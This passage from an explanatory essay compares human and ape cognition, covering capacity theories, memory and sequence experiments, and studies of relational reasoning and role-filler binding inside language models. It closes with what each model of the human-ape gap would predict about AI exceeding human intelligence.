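Most of the apes were orphans, so the team compared 13 orphans with 13 mother-reared apes. The two groups did not differ reliably on the social tasks, though the mother-reared apes did better on the physical ones. Losing a mother can still affect how apes get on with one another. *Early social deprivation negatively affects social skill acquisition* (2014) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing social play in orphaned and mother-reared juvenile chimpanzees. Social tests with a human experimenter may miss this kind of harm.

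The children's early lead on social tasks thus remains when the groups are matched for age and the presence of a caregiver, and a lack of motivation doesn't seem to explain it. The broader claim that chimpanzees can't use human pointing doesn't hold up under better testing. We don't know how much of the social lead would remain if the apes had been raised like children, because neither the orphans nor the mother-reared apes grew up in a human family. The experimenters were also all human, and on some tasks only the apes were behind mesh.

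The obvious next step would be to give the same tests to a large group of apes raised in human homes. But some home-raised apes have suffered badly, especially when people isolated them from other apes and planned poorly for their later lives. Many researchers now consider it unethical to raise apes this way, and the number of enculturated apes is falling.

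## Can more of the same processing produce new abilities?

Children outperform apes of the same age on many kinds of tasks. Humans may have a mechanism that apes lack, or they may just have more of something that every task requires. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue for the second explanation. They think a genetic change in the human line increased information capacity, which is how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. On their theory, this change is enough to explain everything that seems unique to human thinking, from analogies to grammar.

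They call this a strict continuity theory because it adds no new mechanism, yet they also conclude that humans differ in kind. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says Darwin was right about degree, but "those differences in degree lead to differences in the kind". In Macphail's terms, human and ape mechanisms would differ only in degree. Threshold effects would then give humans abilities that no ape has.

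### Three predictions

The theory predicts that:

- other species will have some success on tasks that supposedly require a uniquely human ability;
- species will differ measurably on basic tests of learning and memory;
- small increases in capacity can produce new abilities.

The partial successes of apes, monkeys and crows with relations and nested brackets fit the first prediction. Cantlon and Piantadosi also describe a puzzle-box experiment in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-step and two-step solutions from others, but only children aged three and four learned the three-step solution. In another of their examples, a bonobo could distinguish a request to put water in the Coke from one to put Coke in the water, but had more trouble when someone asked him to give her the peas and the sweet potatoes. He could evidently keep track of which thing went into which, so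 his difficulty may have been the number of things to remember.

This prediction doesn't set the theory apart from its rivals, because Penn and colleagues also expect animals to pass some of these tests, but by simpler methods. The second prediction is more useful because a theory about a special system for grammar or for understanding other minds gives no reason to expect humans to be better at remembering pictures. If humans are better at nearly all simple tasks, an ape could fail a complicated one without lacking any special mechanism.

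### How fast do different species learn?

In an oddity task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food by tipping over the one that differs from the other two. Cantlon and Piantadosi report how many trials different learners needed to get 90% right:

| Learners | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Children aged 3–5 | 203 |
| Children aged 6 | 96 |

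The paper describes 203 as a fifth of the chimpanzees' total, but it is about an eleventh, so either the fraction or one of the totals must be wrong. The animal figures are also uncertain because the experiment included only three chimpanzees and three monkeys, and the two groups overlapped.

The number of trials also depends heavily on the procedure. Thomas and Frost (1983) describe an earlier study in which apes again learned faster than monkeys, taking 530 to 640 trials on a harder oddity task while the monkeys took 940 to 2,060. But these apes needed far fewer trials than the chimpanzees in the table. We can therefore be more confident about the order of the species than about the size of the gaps between them.

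Children don't always learn the task quickly either. In *Children's Performance on “Animal Tests” of Oddity*, Overman, Bachevalier and colleagues (1996) used non-verbal procedures designed for monkeys. Children up to about six did worse than older children, who did as well as adults. But when the experimenters gave some of the struggling children verbal instructions, those children mastered the task rapidly. Their information capacity can't have grown that quickly. They had been slow because they didn't know what to look for, and the same could be true of chimpanzees.

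Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction explains part of the human advantage, but they think humans also have an inherently higher learning rate. They point out that species differ even on simpler tasks. In reversal learning, an animal learns that one of two objects hides food, and then the experimenter moves the food to the other. Apes learn a general strategy of switching when the food disappears. Prosimians, primates such as lemurs, seem to learn each reversal from scratch.

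Cantlon and Piantadosi present this as a case where more capacity leads to a different way of solving a problem, but apes could equally have a mechanism that prosimians lack. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether prosimians would start using the apes' strategy if they had less to learn or remember.

### How much can they remember, and for how long?

Memory tests give humans an advantage too, but its size varies enormously. These are some of the comparisons that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite:

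| Test | Other primates | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Telling sequences apart with 90% accuracy | 400 trials (macaques) | 30 trials |
| Repeating a series of locations | 3 or 4 locations (baboons) | 6 locations |
| Finding matching pairs of face-down cards | Fewer than 4 cards (chimpanzees and macaques) | 12 cards |
| Learning to remember pictures | 3,500–5,000 in three to five years (baboons) | Over 2,500 in five hours |

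They also report that working memory fades about three times faster in pigeons than in monkeys, and three times faster in monkeys than in humans. They estimate that humans have 50 times as much memory capacity as baboons, yet they end by saying that evolution "doubled" human information capacity. These figures could all be right, because doubling one quantity can increase another that depends on it by much more. But the theory doesn't explain why the same increase would let humans remember two or three more locations but 50 times as many pictures.

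Lind and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from some of the same evidence. Both papers rely on a 2017 review of more than 100 experiments on memory for sequences in 14 species. Cantlon and Piantadosi emphasise that humans need far fewer trials, while Lind and two of his co-authors, who wrote the review, emphasise the animals' mistakes. Even after thousands of trials, animals confused a red light followed by a green one with the reverse order, or with two green lights. The reviewers suggested that each light leaves a fading trace in an animal's memory, and that the animal doesn't record the order separately.

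They found no systematic differences between species that reflected their ancestry or way of life. This is hard to reconcile with a theory of gradually increasing capacity, under which primates should remember better than pigeons. If all other species have roughly the same limit and humans are far beyond it, humans may have a different kind of memory.

Lind and colleagues therefore tested bonobos, since nobody had designed a test of this explanation for great apes. Kanzi and another bonobo, Teco, first had to remember whether a square was blue or yellow:

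| Delay before choosing | Kanzi | Teco |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 88% |
| 2 seconds | 71% | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 58% | 57% |
| 10 seconds | 55% | 53% |

After 10 seconds, neither did reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. Lind and colleagues say that humans can do such tasks perfectly after 48 hours. That gap is much larger than the threefold difference between monkeys and humans that Cantlon and Piantadosi report. But people can say "blue" to themselves and remember the word, so language may explain part of the gap.

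These two were among the four bonobos that failed to learn the order of two coloured screens. Kanzi was right 61% to 63% of the time on each of the four sequences, but this doesn't show that he remembered the order. After each mistake, the computer repeated the same sequence until he chose correctly, and the repeats counted towards his score. An ape that guessed the first time and switched after a mistake would get 67% right without remembering anything about the order.

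The evidence fits the fading-trace explanation less well. If that explanation were correct, showing a picture for longer should strengthen its trace and make the ape more likely to choose it later. But Kanzi's and Teco's choices didn't depend reliably on how long they saw each picture. So the bonobos' failure with order fits the idea that only humans have a memory for sequences, but we still don't know why the bonobos failed.

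### Chimpanzees and numerals

Chimpanzees have done surprisingly well on a memory test in which the numerals 1 to 9 appear briefly on a screen and they have to touch the numerals' locations in numerical order. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, chimpanzees practised 50 trials at a time, four times a week, for a year. In a new test with five numerals, they generally performed within the human range. With six, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 80% for humans.

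Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that chimpanzees usually do much worse than humans on memory tests. They are right that one good result can't outweigh the others, especially one that followed about 10,000 practice trials. But it is still hard to explain with a single quantity why apes that can remember five locations at a glance can't learn the order of two colours.

Lind and colleagues have a better answer, which is that the numerals all appear at once, so the chimpanzee doesn't have to remember which appeared first. It only has to remember where each numeral was, because it already knows from training that 1 comes before 2. If memory for locations and memory for the order of events are separate abilities, chimpanzees could be nearly as good as humans at the first and very poor at the second.

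### Why some patterns need more memory

The argument for threshold effects is strongest when a pattern appears only in longer sequences. As we saw, a mind that can hold only three items will normally miss the repetition in ABAB.

Cantlon and Piantadosi use a computer model to study this effect. The model searches for short programs that would produce the sequence it has seen, much like the mental programs that Dehaene and colleagues proposed. Besides "repeat", its operations include "pair", which joins two things. For abbabbabb, it could find this program:

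repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3)

The inner "pair" joins b and b to make bb. The outer "pair" puts a in front to make abb, and "repeat" produces abb three times. We can change the number at the end to continue the pattern for as long as we like, which a learner that had memorised the nine letters couldn't do.

A program is useful as a summary only if it is shorter than the sequence. To compare their lengths, we can count each operation, letter and number as one symbol, a simplified version of the model's measure.

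| Sequence | Letters | Program | Symbols in program | Is the program shorter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABAB | 4 | repeat(pair(A, B), 2) | 5 | No |
| ABABAB | 6 | repeat(pair(A, B), 3) | 5 | Yes |
| abbabb | 6 | repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 2) | 7 | No |
| abbabbabb | 9 | repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3) | 7 | Yes |

ABAB contains a repetition, but it is still easier to memorise than to describe. Cantlon and Piantadosi compared the length of each possible sequence with the length of its shortest program, and found that for short sequences the program was generally no shorter. Programs became useful only when the model could remember more than four or five items. With less memory than that, even an ideal learner would do best to memorise what it saw, so it would have no program to apply to longer sequences.

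The exact threshold depends on the operations we give the model. If one of them alternates two letters, the model can describe ABABA as alternate(A, B, 5). This takes four symbols for five letters, so the program becomes shorter than the sequence one letter sooner than it does with "repeat". A species with the right operations might therefore need less memory to find the same pattern.

The model also starts with the abilities that are in dispute. It can already treat bb as a unit, put that unit inside a larger one and repeat the result. Dehaene and colleagues think animals can't build programs like this. Giving more memory to an animal without these operations would only help it memorise longer sequences. The model shows that too little memory can hide an ability, but not whether apes have it. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves say it is unclear whether other species are limited by memory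 or by the kinds of procedure they can learn.

### A theorem about memory

Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a theorem from computer science. A machine can recognize some sets of sequences, called regular languages, with a fixed amount of memory, however long the sequences are. To check that ABABAB keeps alternating, for example, it only has to store the last letter. But to check that a row of As is followed by the same number of Bs, it has to count the As, and counting higher takes more memory.

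According to the theorem, a machine can recognise only regular languages if its memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that a small increase in memory can produce a qualitatively different computer.

This is true of machines whose memory can grow with the problem, but the memory in our heads has a limit. Doubling a fixed memory lets a machine count higher, but it will still fail on a long enough row of As. The theorem therefore puts humans and chimpanzees in the same class, as long as both are working in their heads. Writing could put humans in a different class, since we can use more paper for a longer problem. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe writing as a way to extend information capacity beyond the brain, but writing is a cultural invention, and their theory is about genetic change.

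### Do children cross the same thresholds?

If capacity limits what a mind can learn, children should acquire new abilities as their capacity grows. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite research in which children could handle relations among two things at age two, three at age five and four at age 11. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" involves four things.

The ages don't fit the theory neatly. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that children become able to represent rules about four items between the ages of three and five, when they also start to understand false beliefs. But the ages they have just cited would put this ability at least six years later. They could say that children solve easier four-item problems first, but they would then need to explain what makes a problem hard besides the number of items.

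Among children aged three to five, performance on tasks that involved combining relations, but not thinking about other minds, accounted for 80% of the age-related variation in false-belief scores. A mechanism used only for thinking about minds wouldn't explain this connection. A general ability to reason about relations would, but that ability could come from either the new system Penn and colleagues proposed or an increase in capacity. Children also learn a great deal of language at this age, which might help with both kinds of task.

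### Is the human brain a larger ape brain?

The theory predicts that human brains look like ape brains with more of the same parts. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that they do, drawing partly on work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. Most regions of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, are larger than the same regions in other primates. Across species, the number of neurons in the cortex predicts how well animals resist an automatic response and how precisely they judge quantities.

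Human embryos and fetuses spend longer making cortical neurons than other primates do, so evolution could plausibly have produced this increase through a genetic change that extended the period. Such a change could have added neurons throughout the cortex, without a separate circuit having to evolve for each new ability. Crows support the idea that more neurons can produce new abilities, because they pack neurons about as densely as primates do, which could explain why they are so capable with such small brains.

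Researchers disagree more about the growth of the prefrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain that helps with planning and self-control. Some think it expanded specially in humans because these abilities were useful. Cantlon and Piantadosi think its growth continues a trend that began in an ancestor we share with other apes, in which different parts of the brain grew together at predictable rates. The front of the cortex may have gained the most neurons just because of how the brain develops. On this view, a large prefrontal cortex could be a by-product of making more neurons in general.

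But even if that is right, it only concerns the amount of brain tissue. Two computers with the same number of components can do different things because the components are connected differently. Similarly, a human brain could have the number of neurons expected of a scaled-up ape brain and still contain a new circuit. To rule this out, we would need to compare the connections and know what they do.

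The genetic argument has a similar gap. Cantlon and Piantadosi say there is growing genetic evidence for species-specific circuits involved in general learning and motivation, but none for circuits dedicated to language, theory of mind or relational reasoning. They give comparisons between identical and fraternal twins as an example of the missing evidence. But twin studies, like studies of *g*, measure differences between people, so they would not detect a language circuit that everyone shared. If humans have their own circuits for general learning, the change may also have involved more than adding neurons.

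### Is greater capacity a cause or a result of language?

Words make it easier to think about complicated things. If you know the word "aunt", you don't have to keep thinking of someone as the sister of a parent. Symbols for "same" and "different" help chimpanzees in the same way. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that language increases information capacity, but they think humans could learn so much language only because their capacity was already unusually high.

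"Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition" estimates that knowing a language requires about 12.5 million bits of information. People learn most of this by adulthood, at an average of around 2,000 bits a day. Apes given years of training have learned at most hundreds of words or symbols, so humans probably start with some advantage. But we can't measure that advantage by an adult's vocabulary, because learning some words makes it easier to learn others.

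The same problem affects many of the memory comparisons. Most adults can name colours, count items and group them into familiar patterns, which leaves them less to remember. Cantlon and Piantadosi call this recoding and admit that it makes species hard to compare. Humans already have better self-control than other primates at age two or three, which Cantlon and Piantadosi see as a sign of a genetic difference. By that age, though, most children have been learning language for a couple of years.

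Children with little access to language could provide better evidence. If they still learned arbitrary rules and sequences much faster than apes, language couldn't be the main reason for the human advantage. Experimenters would have to teach the children and the apes in the same way, using tasks that don't favour people who know the relevant words.

### What would count against the theory?

Researchers need to measure capacity separately from the ability they want to explain. Otherwise, they can easily explain any result after the fact by saying that the animal had enough capacity to pass or too little. Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, argued that quantitative comparisons between species inevitably mix intellectual abilities with other influences on performance, similar to the contextual variables that concerned Macphail.

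Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest some ways round this problem. One is to record how often an animal still makes mistakes after it has stopped improving, which can reveal a lack of motivation. Another is to see how well it predicts the next item in a sequence such as abbacabbacabbac. Suppose it assigns a probability *p* to the item that actually comes next. Its surprise, in bits, is:

surprise = −log₂ *p*

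If a learner gives each of three letters an equal chance of coming next, the probability *p* it assigns to the correct letter is 1/3, and its surprise (−log₂ *p*) is about 1.58 bits. If it has learned the pattern perfectly, *p* is 1 and its surprise is 0. The drop in surprise measures how much it has learned about what comes next. Researchers could use this measure to compare species without asking subjects to explain the pattern.

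However, Cantlon and Piantadosi also say that capacity can vary with the type of information, and even between simple and complex kinds of vision. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If apes have one capacity for objects and another for social events, the theory is compatible with apes scoring well on physical tasks and poorly on social ones. It then starts to resemble theories in which humans have several separate advantages.

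Social learning is an example. In the test battery, toddlers were far better than chimpanzees at copying a solution but no better overall on the physical tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi think learning from others requires more capacity than learning alone because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. They acknowledge that researchers have rarely compared how quickly different species learn in these two ways. An experimenter could let chimpanzees watch a slow demonstration as many times as they liked. If the chimpanzees still learned far less than children who were no better at remembering what they had seen, limited capacity would be a poor explanation for the difference.

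Cantlon and Piantadosi report that when adults have more to keep in working memory, they start matching objects by appearance instead of by their relations. In this respect they behave more like apes, as the theory predicts. But Penn and colleagues' account predicts much the same result, because people would need working memory to bind roles to fillers even if only humans had a system for doing it.

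A better test would match individuals instead of whole species. Researchers could find chimpanzees and young children with similar scores on several measures of memory and learning speed, then teach both groups a new rule that required no more memory than they had. If capacity explains the difference between the species, the two groups should learn the rule about equally well. If only the children learned it, even after ruling out differences in language, experience and motivation, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

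## Do artificial networks acquire abstract reasoning as they grow?

Nobody can enlarge a chimpanzee's brain to see whether it would start to reason like a human one, but engineers routinely enlarge artificial neural networks. A large language model is a network of simple neuron-like units that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large amount of text. Engineers have improved these models largely by adding units, text and computing power, without building in a part for comparing relations. If such a model can reason about relations, then scale and training can produce an ability that Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli thought would be very hard to get from greater capacity alone.

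But language models don't repeat human evolution, because they learn from text written by people who could already reason about relations. That text is full of relational words and worked analogies, and models need far more of it than a child does. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, estimates that someone would have to talk non-stop for over 5,000 years to produce as many words as OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 learned from. He suggests thinking of evolution as the human equivalent of this early training, since it gives people predispositions that let them learn from much less. A model's success can therefore show that one kind of learning is enough for relational reasoning, but not that a larger ape brain would develop it without language.

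### GPT-3 and the alphabet

Holyoak helped to make the case that only humans reason about higher-order relations, but fifteen years later he reported that a machine could do it too. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy, including letter-string puzzles. For example, if *abcd* changes to *abce*, the expected change to *ijkl* is *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Harder puzzles required the same kind of change in a different form, for instance with numbers instead of letters. GPT-3 did better overall than 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

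The comparison depends partly on which answers count as right. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that Webb and colleagues used their own intuitions to decide this, and that the students' accuracy varied widely. Someone who answers *ijke* has also found a consistent rule, replacing the last letter with *e*.

A more serious objection is that GPT-3 had seen the ordinary alphabet many times. A mind that understands "the next one along" as a relation should be able to apply it to any ordered list. But a critique called *Response* (2023) reports that when researchers changed the size of the step between letters or reordered the alphabet, GPT-3's accuracy dropped sharply on most types of problem, while people's stayed high. Lewis and Mitchell also found that GPT models did much worse on altered versions of simple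 letter puzzles, while people did not.

GPT-3's performance did hold up on one type of problem, removing a repeated letter, which requires noticing that two letters are the same but not knowing which letter comes next. So GPT-3 may have had more trouble with the unfamiliar order than with the analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu made a similar argument in a 2025 reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They reported that a later model could solve problems with altered alphabets if it could write and run code to count positions in the list. I find this fairly convincing, because the model still has to work out what to count. But it doesn't support the original claim about GPT-3, which had no such help and failed problems that students found easy.

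### Newer models and unfamiliar problems

GPT-3's failures are now mainly of historical interest. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 have the same form as the letter strings. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5%. But the test dates from 2019, so developers have had years to train models on similar puzzles.

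The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, makes preparation harder. It puts the model in game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal, so the model has to discover both by trying things. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to an April revision of the foundation's paper. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7%.

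Objections based on what GPT-3 couldn't do in 2023, or on what the best models couldn't do in early 2026, are therefore out of date. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% shows that models can come to solve many problems they recently couldn't. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from scale, because companies change a model's size, training data and methods at the same time, and can train it on similar games once a test is public.

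The 62.7% score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. It came from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats models from different companies alike. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Astra's score on unfamiliar problems evidently depended a good deal on how well it could keep track of what had already happened.

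### Looking for symbols inside a network

We can't tell from test scores whether a model represents relations abstractly or gets the answer some other way. Researchers usually can't investigate further with an ape, but with a language model they can examine the activity inside the network and change it.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a very simple rule. In an ABA sequence the third item repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence it repeats the second. They gave models two complete examples made of arbitrary tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by an unfinished third. For example:

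- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, ?

The answer is "ks". Llama-3.1 70B, a model from Meta, got 95% of these problems right. The researchers had chosen the tokens at random, so the model couldn't have relied on having seen them together before.

Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. The first group, in the network's early layers, marks each token with its role, A or B. The second uses the completed examples to predict which role comes next. The third finds the token with that role in the unfinished example, here "ks".

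To test the first step, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token had different roles. For example, the last token is an A in "iac, ilege, iac" but a B in "ilege, iac, iac". They then copied the activity at that position from the second prompt into the first. This should have made no difference if the activity represented only the token "iac", but if it represented the token's role, the model should have treated the ABA prompt as an ABB one and shifted towards answering "ixe". The model's answers did shift in that direction.

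They also switched off the heads with the largest effects, and the model's probability of giving the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all of the other heads in the same layers to lower it as much. So the model was relying on the heads with the largest effects to answer correctly.

The team examined 13 models from four families and found the same three stages in models from every family except GPT-2, whose older, smaller models did poorly on the task. The stages also appeared in letter-string puzzles and in analogies based on synonyms and antonyms, although the verbal analogies seemed to use partly different heads.

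### Is this role–filler binding?

A and B are roles in Penn and colleagues' sense, since any token can fill them. Yang and colleagues trained a simple decoder to tell ABA from ABB using the activity of the first two groups of heads. The decoder was right more than 98% of the time on tokens it had never seen. The heads also kept some information about the particular tokens, so the roles weren't perfectly abstract.

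However, the experiment didn't test how the model joins a role to its filler. Yang and colleagues assumed that it uses a method earlier researchers had described, adding the same abstract label to two things that belong together.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked at binding directly. They tested whether networks use something like a tensor product, a method that one of them, Paul Smolensky, had proposed in 1990. Each filler and each role has its own list of numbers, called a vector. To bind them, you multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's, then add up the results for all the pairs. The full formula is:

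representation = *W*(Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*

Here *fᵢ* is a filler, *rᵢ* is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the network.

We can leave out *W* and *b* to see how this solves the problem of John and Mary. Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), *lover* (1, 0) and *beloved* (1, 1).

| Thought | First pair | Second pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
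| John loves Mary | John as lover: (1, 0, 2, 0) | Mary as beloved: (3, 3, 1, 1) | (4, 3, 3, 1) |
| Mary loves John | Mary as lover: (3, 0, 1, 0) | John as beloved: (1, 1, 2, 2) | (4, 1, 3, 2) |

The two thoughts now have different representations, though both use the same four vectors. The system can also represent a new person as the lover without learning anything new about lovers.

McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the activity inside seven language models, then tested whether the formula's output could replace the actual activity. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", another network could reconstruct every sentence perfectly from the formula's version of the activity at the full stop. They also report that they could edit a model's activity so that "clever" described the lawyer in a sentence instead of the doctor, and the model then behaved as if it had been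 given the edited sentence. When they fitted the formula only to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, the formula still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This would be surprising if the models stored each combination of word and role separately.

I think this amounts to role–filler binding, but many of the roles are simpler than *lover* or *home*. In the simple sentences, the subject was always the second word, so the result doesn't show whether the models were representing grammar or word order. In more complicated sentences, roles based on word order fitted the activity at the full stop much better than roles based on grammar. The researchers also chose which roles to look for, so a good fit shows that the formula captures the information a network uses, but it may not be the simplest description.

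These results weaken the argument that Penn and colleagues based on the difficulty of building binding into a neural network, because networks now learn binding without anyone designing them to. The experiments don't settle whether networks can do everything on Penn and colleagues' list, such as working out how "mother of" relates to "grandmother of" for any subject.

### Does size or experience matter more?

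GPT-2's successors were larger and learned from more text, so although symbol-like mechanisms seem to appear once a network is large enough, the extra text may also explain the difference. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, separated the effects of size and training data by training small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences.

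They measured how far each network relied on abstract roles by changing its activity at the third token of an ABA example:

new activity = old activity − average for ABA + average for ABB

The flip rate is how often this made the network give the answer the other rule requires. It should be high if the network uses abstract roles and low if it has learned facts about particular tokens.

| What varied in training | Least varied | Flip rate | More varied | Flip rate |
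|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200 | About 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules (with 100 tokens) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that always played the same role | All | About 0% | None | 98% |

The last row shows that a network can score almost perfectly on ordinary tests without learning the rule. When every token always played the same role, a network could simply learn which tokens were As and which were Bs. Li and Webb exposed this shortcut by swapping the tokens' roles. Networks trained with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens then failed, while those trained with a much larger one passed. Animals that match relations with familiar pictures but fall to chance with new ones may be taking a similar shortcut.

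The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several standard features that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed high. Even a plain network with no attention heads reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to learn.

Size can't explain these differences either. The standard networks had the same design and nearly the same number of units as the smallest GPT-2 model, and Yang and colleagues found no robust sign in that model of heads that mark abstract roles. A network that small can evidently develop them with the right experience. But Li and Webb's networks learned only one task, whereas GPT-2 had to learn from all kinds of writing, and a larger network may be able to learn such a rule alongside everything else. Li and Webb's networks also reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found, because they developed the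 first group of heads but applied the rule in a different way.

In the dispute about apes, this favours Wasserman's point about experience over an explanation based on capacity alone. A learner with enough capacity may still miss a relation if a narrower habit brings the same reward. But the parallel is limited, because most of these networks saw two million or more examples, and a child needs far fewer.

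### Judging machines by human standards

The anthropocentric bias that affects research on apes can also affect research on machines. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of it in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. One is to overlook that a model can have the ability being tested and still fail because of something else the test requires. The other is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem just because people solve it differently.

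The altered alphabets may be an example of the first, if the models' trouble was with counting. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* gives another. She found that the three stages described by Yang and colleagues were already working in models that still got most answers wrong. When she copied activity from prompts with more examples into prompts with only one, accuracy rose from 17% to 88%. Some of this gain must come from information about the rule in the copied activity. But the model could use that information straight away, so its low score didn't show that it lacked the machinery. Some of the four-year-olds who failed relational matching until they had practised with numbers were in a similar position.

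The second form of bias is harder to avoid, because the dispute is about mechanisms. By Macphail's definition, a machine that gets the same answers as a person by a different mechanism differs from the person in kind, but it may still be reasoning. We also shouldn't reject its symbols because they keep traces of particular words. Yang and colleagues point out that people's reasoning also depends on what a problem is about, and that nobody knows whether human symbols are freer of such traces.

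It is just as easy to overestimate a model's reasoning. A model that has read millions of human arguments can sound as if it reasons like us when it is repeating a familiar pattern, and Li and Webb's networks show that a model can score nearly perfectly by using a shortcut. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, argue that what chatbots currently lack is a body and, apparently, awareness. A model needs neither to complete an ABA sequence, so it could lack both and still represent the relation.

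## What does each model predict about AI surpassing humans?

Psychologists developed the four models of the gap between apes and humans to explain living animals, so none of them predicts anything about machines on its own. We have to add a premise about how AI compares with us, and that premise often affects the prediction more than the model does.

| Model | Added premise | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
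| One scale | AI is on the same scale, which continues well above humans | AI passes the whole human range and may end up as far above us as we are above apes |
| One scale with thresholds | Some thresholds lie above the human level | AI gains abilities that no human has |
| One new capacity | This capacity already lets humans understand anything that can be understood | AI is faster, remembers more and can copy itself, but understands nothing that we couldn't |
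| Several new capacities | AI improves at different abilities at different rates | AI passes humans at different times in different areas |

### If there is one scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that we misjudge the scale of intelligence because we mostly compare people with one another. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, Einstein and the least able adult would be close together, so a steadily improving AI would spend a long time below every human and then quickly pass all of us.

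Suppose a chimpanzee scores 40, humans score from 95 to 105, and AI gains 10 points a year. The AI takes five and a half years to go from the chimpanzee's level to the least able human's, and one more year to reach the most able human's. Five and a half years later, it is as far above the most able human as the least able human is above the chimpanzee.

But these scores are invented, and we have no measure of intelligence that could show whether the human range is narrow. Even in a single game, the range can look wide or narrow depending on where we start measuring. According to *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?*, computers took 18 years to progress from playing Go worse than children to beating the best human player, but only six months to progress from never having won a professional game to being overwhelming world champion.

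The scale also has to continue above us. Kevin Kelly, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already at the limit. Griffiths points out that a person has only one brain and less than a million hours to learn, and that neither restriction applies to machines. Intelligence may have a limit, but it would be a coincidence if humans had reached exactly that limit under those restrictions.

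In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a system could greatly exceed human intelligence:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** combines many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking.

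An AI that surpassed us the way we surpass apes would have the third kind, since a chimpanzee wouldn't learn algebra just by thinking faster. The models differ mainly on whether that kind is possible.

### If there are more thresholds above us

A mind below a threshold may not be able to tell that the threshold exists. An animal whose memory is too small to notice the repetition in ABAB cannot know that it missed a pattern. Humans may likewise be missing patterns that only a mind able to hold 20 relations at once would notice, and an AI might find them easily.

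Writing might get us past some of these thresholds, because it lets us check a long argument one step at a time. But we might never think of the argument if doing so required holding all its parts in mind at once.

The threshold model also predicts that new abilities will be hard to foresee, even if the quantity behind them grows steadily. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed comparing AI models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, which fits the threshold model. But GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. If so,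 perplexity can't explain the new abilities by itself.

A sudden rise in a test score doesn't prove that an AI model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If it improves to 95% per step, it will complete the task 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 could reflect either a crossed threshold or this kind of improvement in reliability.

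### If humans can already understand anything

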